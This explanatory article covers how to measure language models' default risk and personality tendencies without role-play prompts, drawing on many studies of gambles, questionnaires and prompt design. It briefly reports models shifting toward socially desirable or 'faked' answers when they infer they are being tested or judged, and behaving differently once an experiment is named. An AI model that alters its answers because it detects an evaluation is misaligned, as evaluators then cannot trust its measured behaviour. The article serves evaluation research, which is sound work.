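# Measuring a language model's default decision tendencies without role-play instructions

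## What is being measured, and what "prompt-agnostic" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that companies train on huge collections of writing to continue text, then train further to act as an assistant. People use these assistants to get investment advice, review medical cases and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Much of this work involves choices that have no single right answer, such as how much risk to accept or when to stop looking and decide. A *tendency* is a model's lean toward one kind of choice across many situations where other choices were open. Researchers try to measure tendencies mostly with questionnaires and games borrowed from psychology and economics.

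Models also follow role-play instructions, which makes their default tendencies harder to measure. Suppose a tester offers a model either 9 tokens for certain or a coin toss for 20 tokens or nothing. The model takes the coin toss if the tester first tells it that it is a daring investor, but takes the 9 tokens without that instruction. Neither choice necessarily describes the model's default tendency. The coin toss may show only that the model can play a role. The 9 tokens may show caution, but they may equally result from the wording of the question or a habit of picking whichever option comes first.

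In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave the broker Charles Schwab's seven-question investor questionnaire to three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, a hundred times each. With the standard prompt, the average risk-tolerance scores were 24.7, 20.0 and 19.7 respectively. The scores rose to between 34 and 39 when the first line described a risk-seeking individual, and fell to between 9 and 11 when it described a risk-averse one. Changing that line shifted every model's score by much more than the models differed from one another under the standard prompt. The standard prompt also assigned a role, though a thin one, because it began "Suppose you are an individual investor".

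A *role-play instruction* is text that tells the model to answer as a given character, profession or personality. Many papers call it a persona prompt. The *default condition* is the model as released, given a task but no role or personality. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), for example, the experimenters left the persona slot of their prompt empty, so the model received only the task instructions.

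### How a model arrives at an answer

A model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (no relation to the tokens in the gamble). Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. In symbols, the model supplies

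P(next token | all the text so far),

and an answer is a series of draws. If a prompt ends by requesting A or B, a model might put 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B, and a hundred runs will then give about seventy As. Many recent models write out some reasoning before they give the letter, and the reasoning becomes part of the text on which the letter depends.

So one answer is weak evidence, and we need to estimate a probability. That probability always depends on both the model and the prompt. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gives a reason to expect phrasing to affect it: training exposes a model to language, not to ideas, so the same idea in different words is a different input.

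A user types only part of this input. The user's message usually comes after a *system prompt*, in which the developer, or a company that builds on the model, sets out how the model should behave. A *chat template* adds markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. The model's behavior also depends on its training. A *base model* has learned only to continue text, and *post-training* then turns it into an assistant with a particular manner.

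In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave sixteen post-trained models nearly empty prompts, consisting of short openers such as "Actually," with no chat template, and collected 256,000 continuations. The GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time, while the Llama models wrote about literature in 9.1% of cases, more often than the other families. Model families therefore differ even when the prompt contains almost nothing. The chat template also matters a good deal. When Kwon and Zou put "Let's think step by step." inside one, models often replied by asking what the user wanted to think through, a behavior they had acquired in post-training. Kwon and Zou tested only models with downloadable weights, because a hosted service may add instructions that the tester never sees. For a hosted model, the default condition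 can only mean the service as the company delivers it. Whether the assistant that post-training produces is itself a role is a separate dispute; the subtitle of *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses the phrase "default persona".

### Self-reports and behavioural tasks

A tester can ask a model to describe itself or give it a choice to make. The first method yields a *self-report*. In a typical item from *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the model reads a statement that the speaker prefers government bonds or bank deposits to stocks, even at a lower expected return. It then answers yes or no to whether it would say such a thing.

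In a *behavioural task*, the tester infers the tendency from the model's choices, not from how it describes itself. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens and presented each amount fifty times. As the sure amount rises, a model switches at some point from the gamble to the sure amount. The switching point estimates the model's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount it values exactly as much as the gamble. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a certainty equivalent well below 10 indicates risk aversion and one above 10 indicates a liking for risk. The estimate was 7.57 for GPT-4.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Because the sure amounts varied in whole tokens, 9.49 is effectively risk-neutral.

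Questionnaires and records of choices can disagree. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), models endorsed the view that one should think before acting and then often recommended impulsive actions. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added fixed patterns to the internal activity of four small open models. They used the same pattern while a model filled in questionnaires and while it played two games in which a player can continue for more reward at the risk of losing it. Patterns derived from descriptions of personality shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and test, but shifted play in none of 40. For risk-taking, at least in models of that size, a questionnaire score is a poor substitute for a record of choices.

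Most of the personality questionnaires that researchers give to models cover the *Big Five*, the standard set of traits in personality psychology:

- Openness is imagination, curiosity and a taste for new experience.
- Conscientiousness is orderliness, a sense of duty and the drive to achieve.
- Extraversion is the outgoing, energetic, sociable side of a person.
- Agreeableness is warmth toward other people and readiness to cooperate with them.
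- Neuroticism is proneness to worry and distress.

Research on risk considers these traits because they correlate with risk-taking in people. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reviews studies in which open and extraverted people took more risks and agreeable and neurotic people took fewer. These findings cannot be assumed to hold for language models.

### Two requirements in one phrase

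"Prompt-agnostic" has no settled definition. In *PAFT* (2025), short for prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, it describes training on many phrasings of an instruction so that the model still performs well on phrasings it has not seen. This sense does not involve roles. A reader interested in personality is more likely to take the phrase to mean that the model was not told whom to be. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) criticizes existing personality tests on both grounds: small changes in phrasing shift the scores, and the tests confuse a role the model is playing with its own disposition.

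A *prompt-agnostic task* must assign the model no role, and its result must not depend on how the tester words the task.

A prompt can assign no role and still produce results that depend on its language. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) used the prompt "Pick a word. Reply with one word only." Of 44 models, 27 answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries, and the word made up 41% of all answers. In other languages, models still settled on stock words, but the words were different, such as "cat" in Japanese and Polish and "peace" in Hebrew, Arabic and Amharic. The preference for "serendipity" is therefore a finding about English prompts.

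Agents that act over many steps show the same split. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested small models with prompts that gave them freedom or no goal, then reworded the prompts. A model's tendency to produce files or mostly reread existing ones persisted across rewordings, but other behaviour changed. In an education scenario, Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another.

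The opposite failure is harder to notice because the results look good. A model instructed to be a daring investor might take the coin toss in all thirty phrasings, but this consistency would reflect the instruction rather than the model's default tendency.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) treats the two requirements separately in a game about companies racing to develop AI. Its baseline contained no persona sentence. A second version contained a neutral sentence as long as the persona sentences, to separate the effect of extra text from that of a personality. The study also tested whether choices held across equivalent descriptions of the game. The paper accurately calls its personas "prompt conditions, not measured psychological traits".

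Both requirements call for judgement in borderline cases. Mikaelson and colleagues changed "50% chance of 20 Tokens" to "5 in 10 times you receive 20 Tokens", which clearly leaves the gamble the same. They also tried adding that a financial advisor would review the answer, and treated this too as a change that shouldn't affect a genuine preference. That is more doubtful, since plenty of people with settled preferences choose differently when someone is checking. As for roles, even with the bare gamble they told the model it was playing a choice game, which already creates expectations. Since every task comes with a prompt, a tester can only vary the prompt and see what stays the same.

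### The claim in a form that can fail

Published versions of the claim differ in strength. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) makes the modest claim in its title. *EigenBench* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that models have measurable tendencies that persist across prompts. It tested five models with five personas, one of them neutral, and found that the persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the model for 21%. The 21% gives the hypothesis some support, as the paper argues, but the split depends on the choice of personas, and more extreme ones would have reduced the model's share. *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that tendencies persist even under instructions to the contrary, but the tendencies it tested this way were ones the researchers had trained into the models.

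A default tendency doesn't have to resist instructions that strongly. A cautious model that becomes bold when asked still has a cautious default, and most users will get that default. The claim does require the following, and each item can turn out to be false.

1. Models differ in the default condition. This is less of a formality than it sounds. When Mikaelson and colleagues had nine models gamble for tokens of their own, five came out with the identical certainty equivalent of 9.50.
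2. The differences persist when the tester runs the same prompt again (*sampling stability*) and when the tester rewords it without changing the task (*wording stability*). In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picking out genes from laboratory data gave highly stable answers to each of two similar prompts, but the answers changed from one prompt to the other.
3. Models keep their order from one task to another, which is *rank-order stability*. If one model is more cautious than another with tokens, it should also be the more cautious of the two in a different kind of risky choice, such as a medical one.
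4. The differences do not come from *response bias*, a habit of choosing one end of a scale, one label or one position whatever the content.
5. The measured tendency predicts what the model does outside the test. Mikaelson and colleagues concede that answers to lotteries may not predict conduct in settings that matter for safety.

If wording or response bias explains the differences, the claim does not describe the models. If the claim fails only to predict how models behave outside the test, it is still true of how they answer gambles, but most people who hear that a model is "risk-averse" will take it to mean more than that.

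### Reliability and validity

Psychologists call a measurement *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a questionnaire five times on each of a set of models, scoring them from compliant to persuasive. Average scores ranged from 86.0 to 94.6, and the standard deviation over one model's five runs was between 0.6 and 2.1 points. That variation is small enough to tell the extremes apart, and He and colleagues describe the profiles as stable. But every run used the same standardised scenarios, so the results establish only test-retest reliability. They don't show whether a reworded questionnaire would place the models in the same order, which would be parallel-forms reliability.

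A measurement is *valid* if the result means what people say it means, and a reliable measurement can be entirely invalid. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models. Five of the models returned the same number for every item. They agreed with "I worry about things" exactly as much as with "I keep my cool", a *reverse-keyed item*, on which a high answer indicates less of the trait. Of the 60 neuroticism items, 27 are reverse-keyed. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 5 throughout therefore scores 3.2 for neuroticism, close to the middle, on every run, regardless of any tendency to worry.

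## What role-play instructions do to a model's self-description

Researchers use role-play instructions to change a model's personality score deliberately, unlike response habits, which distort it unintentionally. They have become good at writing these instructions. Anyone judging a published score needs to know how the instructions work, because some of the best-known personality results for language models come from models that were told to answer as someone else.

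### How a tester writes a personality into a prompt

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) describe the most detailed method in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which they later extended to 18 models, up to GPT-4o. They started from adjectives that psychologists use to mark the low and high ends of each Big Five trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, and expanded the list to 104. They then added qualifiers to turn each pair into a nine-level scale, from "extremely silent" at level 1, through "a bit silent" at level 4 and "neither silent nor talkative" at level 5, to "extremely talkative" at level 9.

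A prompt for level 4 extraversion instructs the model, roughly, to respond in a way that matches a description. The description includes a few everyday facts about the speaker, such as liking to remodel homes, followed by a list of traits, such as being a bit introverted, a bit silent and a bit timid. The prompt then gives the model a questionnaire item to rate.

The method works well on questionnaires. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's median extraversion score was 1.02 at the lowest requested level and 4.90 at the highest. Scores rose closely in step with the requested level in eleven of the twelve models that Serapio-García and colleagues tried to shape. Small models had less range, with Mistral 7B Instruct moving only from 2.32 to 3.10. Setting all five traits at once was harder, and the average gap between GPT-4o's low and high scores shrank from about 3.5 points to 2.5.

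*The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) summarises two simpler methods from work by Jiang and colleagues in 2022. A *keyword prompt* lists adjectives for one trait without grading them. For a *generated description*, a language model expands the keywords into a short character sketch, such as one of a very friendly person who loves company. Both give the model more detail than the obvious prompt, "You are extraverted".

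### Scores under a role

In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared these methods on nine models, using a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. They also wrote reversed descriptions, which turn the outgoing character into a withdrawn one. The table shows how Mixtral-8x7B, a Mistral model with downloadable weights, scored on two traits when the prompts targeted each one.

| Prompt | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
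|---|---|---|
| No trait prompt | 2.14 | 1.86 |
| One sentence naming the trait | 2.63 | 3.75 |
| Keywords | 5.00 | 3.75 |
| Generated description | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Reversed description | 1.25 | 1.13 |

With the keywords in the prompt, Mixtral scored 5, the maximum, which means it gave the most extraverted answer to every item it answered. But the model could score highly just by matching the items to the prompt. The keywords for extraversion are "active, assertive, energetic, enthusiastic, outgoing, and talkative", and one of the questionnaire's items is "Has an assertive personality".

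Scores under a role also hide how the models differ without one. With the generated description, seven of the nine models scored exactly 5.00 for extraversion, but the same seven ranged from 2.14 to 4.25 without a trait prompt. A tester who saw only the role-play scores would mistake the effect of the description for a similarity between the models.

The single sentence "You are extraverted" was much less effective. GPT-4's score fell from 3.50 to 3.00 because it chose the midpoint on every item. A role-play instruction can therefore change a model's score without getting the model to take on the role.

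Serapio-García and colleagues concluded that personality scores from larger models trained to follow instructions can be reliable and valid, but their tests measured how consistently a model portrays a described person. They gave each model two questionnaires under 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 biographical sketches with different wordings of the instructions and the answer scale, and treated each prompt as a separate respondent. A model did well if the respondents who scored high on a trait in one questionnaire also scored high on it in the other. The average correlation was 0.90 for GPT-4o, 0.80 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B, and zero for the base version. Even the prompts with no trait adjectives told the model to match a biographical sketch, so none of the runs took place in the default condition.

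The same caution applies to the free-writing test, in which four models wrote social media updates in character and software estimated the writer's personality from the text. These estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The models were clearly doing more than matching words, but the same descriptions had shaped both the questionnaire answers and the updates, so we would expect the two to agree whatever the model is like without a description.

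### Traits expressed in conversation

Self-description is only one place to look for a trait. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 hold ten-turn conversations with another copy of itself and asked a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rate the personality that one speaker expressed. They varied three parts of that speaker's prompt:

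- The personality line either named no trait or gave the keywords for a high level of one Big Five trait.
- The role was a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there.
- The style line asked for emotional expression, for rational expression or for nothing in particular.

This gives 54 combinations, and Nagao and colleagues generated 20 conversations for each, in both English and Japanese. Their baseline is a chat partner with no trait or style, which they regard as reflecting the model's default way of expressing itself.

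Against that baseline, keywords for openness and neuroticism clearly raised the ratings, while keywords for conscientiousness and agreeableness had weaker effects. In an analysis of variance of the English chats, with all three styles included, whether the prompt named the trait accounted for about 73% of the variation in ratings for both openness and neuroticism, 33% for extraversion, 10% for agreeableness and under 7% for conscientiousness. The style line accounted for more of the variation in agreeableness (45%) and conscientiousness (64%).

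A small effect in one direction does not mean that a trait is fixed. Every trait prompt asked for a high level, so if GPT-5.2 already came across as conscientious and agreeable, its ratings had little room to rise on a five-point scale. Li and colleagues found such a limit when they had nine models describe how they would handle everyday situations. The average rating for conscientiousness was 5.0 before anyone prompted for it. A generated description couldn't raise that, but a reversed one lowered it to 2.33.

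Even in the baseline, which names no trait, the model plays a chat partner called Alice who is talking to someone called Mary. Making Alice a salesperson, again with no trait named, raised the ratings for conscientiousness and lowered those for openness. In one sample conversation, when asked to be as emotional as possible, Alice confided that she had been overwhelmed and lonely for weeks. In another, when asked to be rational, she helped Mary rank her tasks for Monday by deadline and effort. GPT-5.2 made up the lonely weeks to follow an instruction about style, so it would be a mistake to count them as evidence of anxiety in the model.

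### What a successful role prompt establishes

These experiments show that capable models represent personality traits in some detail. GPT-4o can distinguish "a bit timid" from "very timid" and answer accordingly, and models can carry a requested trait into free writing and conversation. This ability does not show that a model has the trait itself. A person who isn't talkative can fill in a questionnaire on behalf of a talkative stranger, and the answers will show only that this person knows what talkative people are like. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) similarly argues that being steerable and measurable does not make trait scores valid measurements of a personality.

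A model can have a default tendency and still act differently when instructed, as when a cautious model becomes bold on request. Mixtral-8x7B scored 2.14 on extraversion without a role and 5.00 with one. The 2.14 may be a poor measurement of its default, since questionnaire scores also shift with wording, but the 5.00 is not evidence that the 2.14 is wrong.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that most models' average Big Five profiles hardly changed when the prompts introduced personas. This is some evidence that a model's default persists under role-play, but it is limited, because an average over many personas can stay the same while individual personas raise or lower the scores. A change in self-description also does not necessarily mean a change in behavior. In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) used the nine-level prompts in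 experiments on choices, and some effects were the opposite of those in people.

### Why some traits resist prompting

A common proposal is that post-training gives the assistant an agreeable and calm default, which then limits what a prompt can do. There is good evidence for such a default. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), modern models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, tested nine models with 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They found that post-training raised agreeableness and conscientiousness and lowered the three antisocial "Dark Triad" traits: Machiavellianism (a manipulative, cynical outlook), narcissism and psychopathy. Prompts had limited success in producing high psychopathy or low conscientiousness,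 as one would expect if training had pushed the models the other way.

The proposal claims, however, both that models start out agreeable and calm and that they drift back there when a prompt asks for something else, and the evidence for these two claims differs. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (Molchanova, Mikhailova et al., 2025) reports such drift in four older models. Most of the models wrote texts that seemed calm even when the prompt specified high neuroticism, and several wrote texts that seemed agreeable when the prompt specified the reverse. GPT-4o was one of the models that leaned toward agreeableness, although its questionnaire score for that trait had dropped to 1.07 under the nine-level prompts. The prompts differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can score low on a trait in a questionnaire more easily than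 it can keep the trait out of its writing.

GPT-5.2 did not resist in this way. In the English chats that Nagao and colleagues generated, the keywords for neuroticism produced the maximum rating under every style. The difference could be because GPT-5.2 is a newer model, or because adjectives such as "anxious" and "touchy" may be easier to act out in a conversation than a trait score is in an answer to a question. Measurement error may also contribute, because the automatic classifier that Molchanova and colleagues used agreed least with human annotators on neuroticism. The calm starting point is compatible with both results, since a low default leaves the most room to rise. The drift back seems to depend on the model and task, so a tester should not assume it will occur.

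The agreeable default may also be partly a reaction to the questionnaire. *Beyond Persona Prompting* cites evidence that models shift toward socially desirable answers once they infer that they are taking a personality test.

### Recording every instruction in force

An instruction can change a model's self-description even if it doesn't name a trait. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, measured the Dark Triad in seven models. For the baseline, they told the models that their answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In another condition, they described the test as part of selection for a job at a psychological treatment centre. Most models scored lower on the dark traits when the setting gave them a reason to look good, and higher when it gave them a reason to look bad. An explicit instruction to look bad had a much larger effect than the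 setting alone.

Even a sentence that testers add for convenience can change how a model describes itself. In *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits*, Sorokovikova, Rezagholi and colleagues (2024) ran a 120-item questionnaire with and without the line "Answer as if you were a person". They first added the line because some models refused to rate themselves on the grounds that they were AI. At the middle setting for randomness, Mixtral scored 3.75 for openness and GPT-4 scored 3.43 without the line. With it, they scored 3.46 and 3.45. The gap between the models shrank from 0.32 to 0.01, so a reader who saw only the second pair of scores could not have known about the original difference.

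So a tester should keep the complete text the model received, not just the questions. That includes the system prompt, the chat template, any earlier turns, the answer format and stock openings such as "You are a helpful assistant", which Li and colleagues used even in their questionnaire baseline. For a hosted model, the tester should also record the exact version, the date and whether access was through the company's chat app or its programming interface, and note that any hidden instructions are unknown. If a model will answer some items only when told to answer as a person would, the tester should run the remaining items with and without that instruction and report how much the scores change.

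## Building a task that assigns no role

Even without a role-play instruction, a task still depends on its prompt. The tester has to write the text the model responds to, choose the settings and decide which replies count as answers. Any of these can reintroduce a role or push the model toward one option.

### The tendency and the choice

A behavioural task needs a choice that models with more of the tendency make differently from models with less. Economists have many such choices. *Behavior Bench (Beta)* borrows from the Global Preferences Survey, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries, to measure six tendencies in models, including risk tolerance, patience, and readiness to return a favor or to retaliate. A patient model, for example, chooses a larger reward later over a smaller one now. "Caution" is too vague to measure this way, since a model might turn down gambles and still never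 double-check its work.

Both options also have to be reasonable. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. In their sample question, one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other has 12% and 20%. There is no correct answer, so the choice shows how much risk the model accepts for extra return. If one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk, choosing it would show only that the model had understood the question. A few such items are still worth including as attention checks.

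### Gamble, scenario or game

An abstract gamble gives testers the most control, because they know the exact average payoff and can change one number at a time. Mikaelson and colleagues use tokens with no exchange value as payoffs. Training data contains a lot about how people treat money, so answers about dollars may only reflect human attitudes. The drawback is that a bare gamble looks like an arithmetic exercise, and a model may calculate the averages and pick the larger one. Wording can encourage this. When Mikaelson and colleagues tested gambles worth $10 to $10 million, their prompt stated the average payoff, so the model didn't have to calculate it.

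A realistic scenario is closer to what people ask models to do, but it adds reasons for choosing that are unrelated to a taste for risk. In a farming scenario, for example, a familiar crop may be a better choice than an experimental one because a failed harvest would ruin the farm. According to *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), the narrative around a task also activates behavior specific to that domain, strongly enough to override persona instructions.

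Games require many decisions in a row, and those decisions have consequences. In poker, a tester can count how often a model enters a hand it could have folded, and how often it raises before the shared cards appear. Those choices also depend on the model's skill and its predictions of what opponents will do, so a model that seems bold may only be playing poorly.

The abstract gamble is the best choice for a first measurement because mistakes in it are easiest to find, and scenarios can follow. Mikaelson and colleagues ran numbers-only gambles of several sizes and spreads so that they could subtract a model's response to the numbers before attributing the rest of its response to a scenario.

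### Roles that slip in unnoticed

Even a role that doesn't mention risk can change risky choices. In *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested three models on lotteries. GPT-4 Turbo was the most risk-averse of the three when it had no persona. It became the least risk-averse when the prompt gave it a persona with a specified age, sex, education, marital status and place of residence.

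Testers often write a role into a scenario without meaning to. One scenario in the battery that Mikaelson and colleagues used begins "You are a senior fund manager at a pension fund". The model must choose between a certain return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year on teachers' retirement savings. In a sample reply, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose the certain return and cited fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in the beneficiaries' interest. That answer is sensible for a fund manager, so it is weak evidence about the model's default. A version without the role would describe the two funds and ask for a choice.

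Shorter phrases cause the same problem. "You are a trader" names an occupation that people associate with risk. The sample question from Buchanan and Foster refers to "your annual financial portfolio", which gives the model the role of an investor. The hotel-choice benchmark *PriceBench* uses no role play by its own account, but its prompt tells the model that it is booking a room for one night. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) classes both an empty system prompt and "You are a helpful assistant." as minimal, although a helpful assistant is a character with a recognizable manner.

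To find hidden roles, the tester can check whether each sentence describes the options or the chooser. The tester should remove a sentence like "you manage pensions", which describes the chooser, but can keep "the fund may return 12%", which describes an option. If the task makes no sense without the removed sentence, the tester can substitute another occupation and see whether the choices change. The tester should also fix who receives the payoff, because some models are more cautious with a person's tokens than with their own.

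### System prompt and memory

The simplest default condition has no system prompt. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compares 72 system prompts with a baseline that omits the system message, which shows what any system prompt adds. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models associated themselves with good things, and that the effect remained very large with no system prompt. The paper takes this as evidence against role-playing, since nobody had assigned a role. That holds for the tester's instructions, but post-training may already have supplied a role.

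Some chat templates insert a default system message when the tester doesn't supply one. If the model's weights are downloadable, the tester can check for this by printing the full text that reaches the model. A fixed system prompt makes sense if the claim is about a product that always runs with one, or if the answer-format instructions have to go there. In that case, "Respond to the user." is safer than anything beginning with "You are".

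Each decision should normally start in a new conversation. Otherwise the model may match its later answers to its earlier ones. Mikaelson and colleagues also gave no hint that other amounts would follow, so that the model could not infer a sensible middle from the range.

Jia and colleagues instead showed the model a whole list of lottery pairs at once, 14 in each of the first two lists, and asked for the row at which it would switch from option A to option B. The model kept its history through three lists, and the experimenters then cleared it and started again, for 300 runs in all. Each of the first two lists replaced 14 separate questions with one. But the format forces a single switch, and the instructions for those two lists accepted only rows 1 to 13, so a model that preferred the same option in every row had no way to answer. In a game with repeated rounds, the tester has to keep the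 history and should then count the whole game as one observation.

### Temperature and reasoning

*Temperature* is the setting that controls how widely the sampling routine spreads its draws. A model gives each possible next token a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. For two answers, A and B, it implies

P(A) / P(B) = exp((score of A − score of B) / temperature).

A model that picks A 70% of the time at temperature 1 would pick it 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and close to 100% as the temperature approaches 0, so a low temperature can make a slight lean look like a firm preference. *PriceBench* uses temperature 0 because the results are easier to reproduce, and gets its variation from thousands of different hotel choices. Mikaelson and colleagues repeated each question at temperature 1, which shows how strong the lean is. Sampling is unnecessary for models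 with downloadable weights, because the model's scores for A and B can be read directly. Buchanan and Foster did this, and estimated the scores from repeated choices only for hosted models.

Reading the scores works only if the answer is a single token, with no reasoning before it. Buchanan and Foster compare such answers to quick, intuitive judgement in people. Mikaelson and colleagues could not switch reasoning off in several current models. Reasoning lets a model calculate averages, so it can change the tendency itself as well as the noise around it. For a claim about an assistant that people use, the tester should keep the reasoning setting that users get. If the model also allows direct answers, a second series without reasoning is worth running, but the tester should never pool the two sets of results.

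### Refusals

Some replies contain no choice. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every time Mikaelson and colleagues asked it to gamble with its own tokens. In a scenario about how many decisions an AI may make without human review, the refusal rate was 89% when the gamble came first and 1% when the safe option came first. A safety filter produced the refusals without giving a reason, and Mikaelson and colleagues left the model out of their comparison.

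Dropping individual refusals can skew the result, because the remaining answers may not be typical. Suppose that in 50 runs a model takes the sure amount 24 times, gambles 16 times and refuses 10 times. It chose the sure amount in 60% of the 40 runs it answered. Across all 50 runs, the share would be 48% if every refusal had been a gamble and 68% if every refusal had been a sure choice. Since that range includes 50%, the tester can't say which option the model prefers. Reporting the range is more honest than reporting only 60%, which would hide this uncertainty.

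When a reply is only badly formatted, it is reasonable to ask again. *PriceBench* asks again up to three times, with a stricter reminder to give only the letter. If that fails, it accepts any matching letter in the reply, which could count a refusal beginning "As an AI" as choosing option A.

### Whether the prompt gives away the test

A prompt that mentions risk attitudes or a psychology study tells the model what the tester is looking for. Famous experiments raise a further problem, because a model's training data describes both the procedure and the usual result. Three comparisons help to separate a default tendency from a performance:

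- Run the task with the experiment named and again disguised as routine work. An effect that appears only under the name is not a default tendency, though a disguise does not guarantee that the model failed to recognize the experiment.
- Run the textbook version and one with the same structure but invented content. An effect that survives the change is not word-for-word recall. It may still come from a general idea of how such experiments turn out.
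- Run it with and without a persona. This shows whether the effect depends on an instruction about character.

Researchers have combined all three comparisons in five classic experiments. They ran four of the five on a single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and the results without a persona differed between experiments.

- **Conformity.** Scripted peers all give the same wrong answer to an easy question. The model never went along with them in the disguised version. When the prompt named the experiment, it did so in 83% of textbook trials and 39% of trials with invented content. Two Llama models hardly conformed in either case.
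- **Anchoring.** An arbitrary number comes before a request for an estimate. It had no effect on facts the model knew. For invented quantities the model more or less repeated the number, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. That may be reasonable, since the number was the only information available.
- **Framing.** The same gamble appears once as a gain and once as a loss. In disguise, the model took the sure option almost every time under both descriptions. Under its name, the usual human pattern appeared, and it was stronger with invented content than with the textbook story.
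- **Sunk cost.** People tend to continue a failing project because they have already paid for it. The model showed no such effect in any version.
- **Minimal groups.** The model divides rewards between members of arbitrary groups. The main result was refusal, at 24% in the named textbook version. Adding a persona, agreeable or disagreeable, cut that to about 2%.

The framing result matters most for measuring risk. A tester who named the experiment would have recorded a shift between caution and boldness that did not appear in the disguised task. Each version of the task used only one scenario, so the size of this shift is less certain than its dependence on naming the experiment. The minimal-groups result shows that a role can also change which answers can be counted.

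The main measurement should therefore come from a disguised task. Other clues may still lead the model to treat the task as a test, but the prompt does not supply the expected answer.

### One measurement in full

The table sets out these decisions for the gamble over 20 tokens. The left-hand column can serve as a checklist for other tasks.

| Decision | Setting for this gamble |
|---|---|
| Tendency and choice | Preference for a sure amount or a gamble |
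| Type of task | Abstract, with tokens that buy nothing |
| Recipient of the payoff | The model, in every run |
| Role | None: no sentence describes the chooser |
| System prompt | Absent |
| Memory | New conversation for each decision |
| Temperature | 1, with 50 runs for each sure amount |
| Reasoning | As users get it, and separately without it if possible |
| Refusals | A third outcome, reported with the range |
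| Disclosure | No mention of risk attitudes or an experiment |
| Order and labels | Balanced across runs |

The gamble is an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, so its *expected value*, or average payoff, is 10 tokens. The sure amounts run from 5 to 15. Suppose the model gambles when the sure amount is 5, 6 or 7, and takes the sure amount from 8 upward. Its certainty equivalent lies between 7 and 8, so the estimate is 7.5. The *risk premium* is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent:

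10 − 7.5 = 2.5 tokens.

This model gives up 2.5 tokens on average to avoid uncertainty, which makes it *risk-averse*. A *risk-neutral* model has a certainty equivalent of 10 and a premium of zero. A *risk-seeking* model might choose the gamble over every sure amount up to 12 and take the sure amount only from 13. Its certainty equivalent would be 12.5 and its premium −2.5, because it gives up average payoff to gamble.

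The sure amount changes in steps of one token, which limits the precision of the estimate. A risk-neutral model gambles when the sure amount is 9 or less and takes the sure amount when it is 11 or more, but at exactly 10 it has no reason to prefer either. The estimate is 9.5 if the model always takes the sure amount at 10, and 10.5 if it always gambles. A premium of half a token is therefore not evidence of risk aversion in this task.

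Many models do not switch so cleanly. For them, Mikaelson and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the share of runs in which the model takes the sure amount:

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × sure amount))).

The certainty equivalent is the amount at which this probability is one half, which is −a/b. A model that takes the sure amount in 15 of 50 runs at 7 tokens and 35 of 50 at 8 might have a = −12.75 and b = 1.7, which again gives 7.5. A larger b means a more abrupt switch, and two models with the same certainty equivalent can have very different values of b. For single-token answers, temperature changes only the steepness, because the probability is one half at any temperature when the two options have equal scores.

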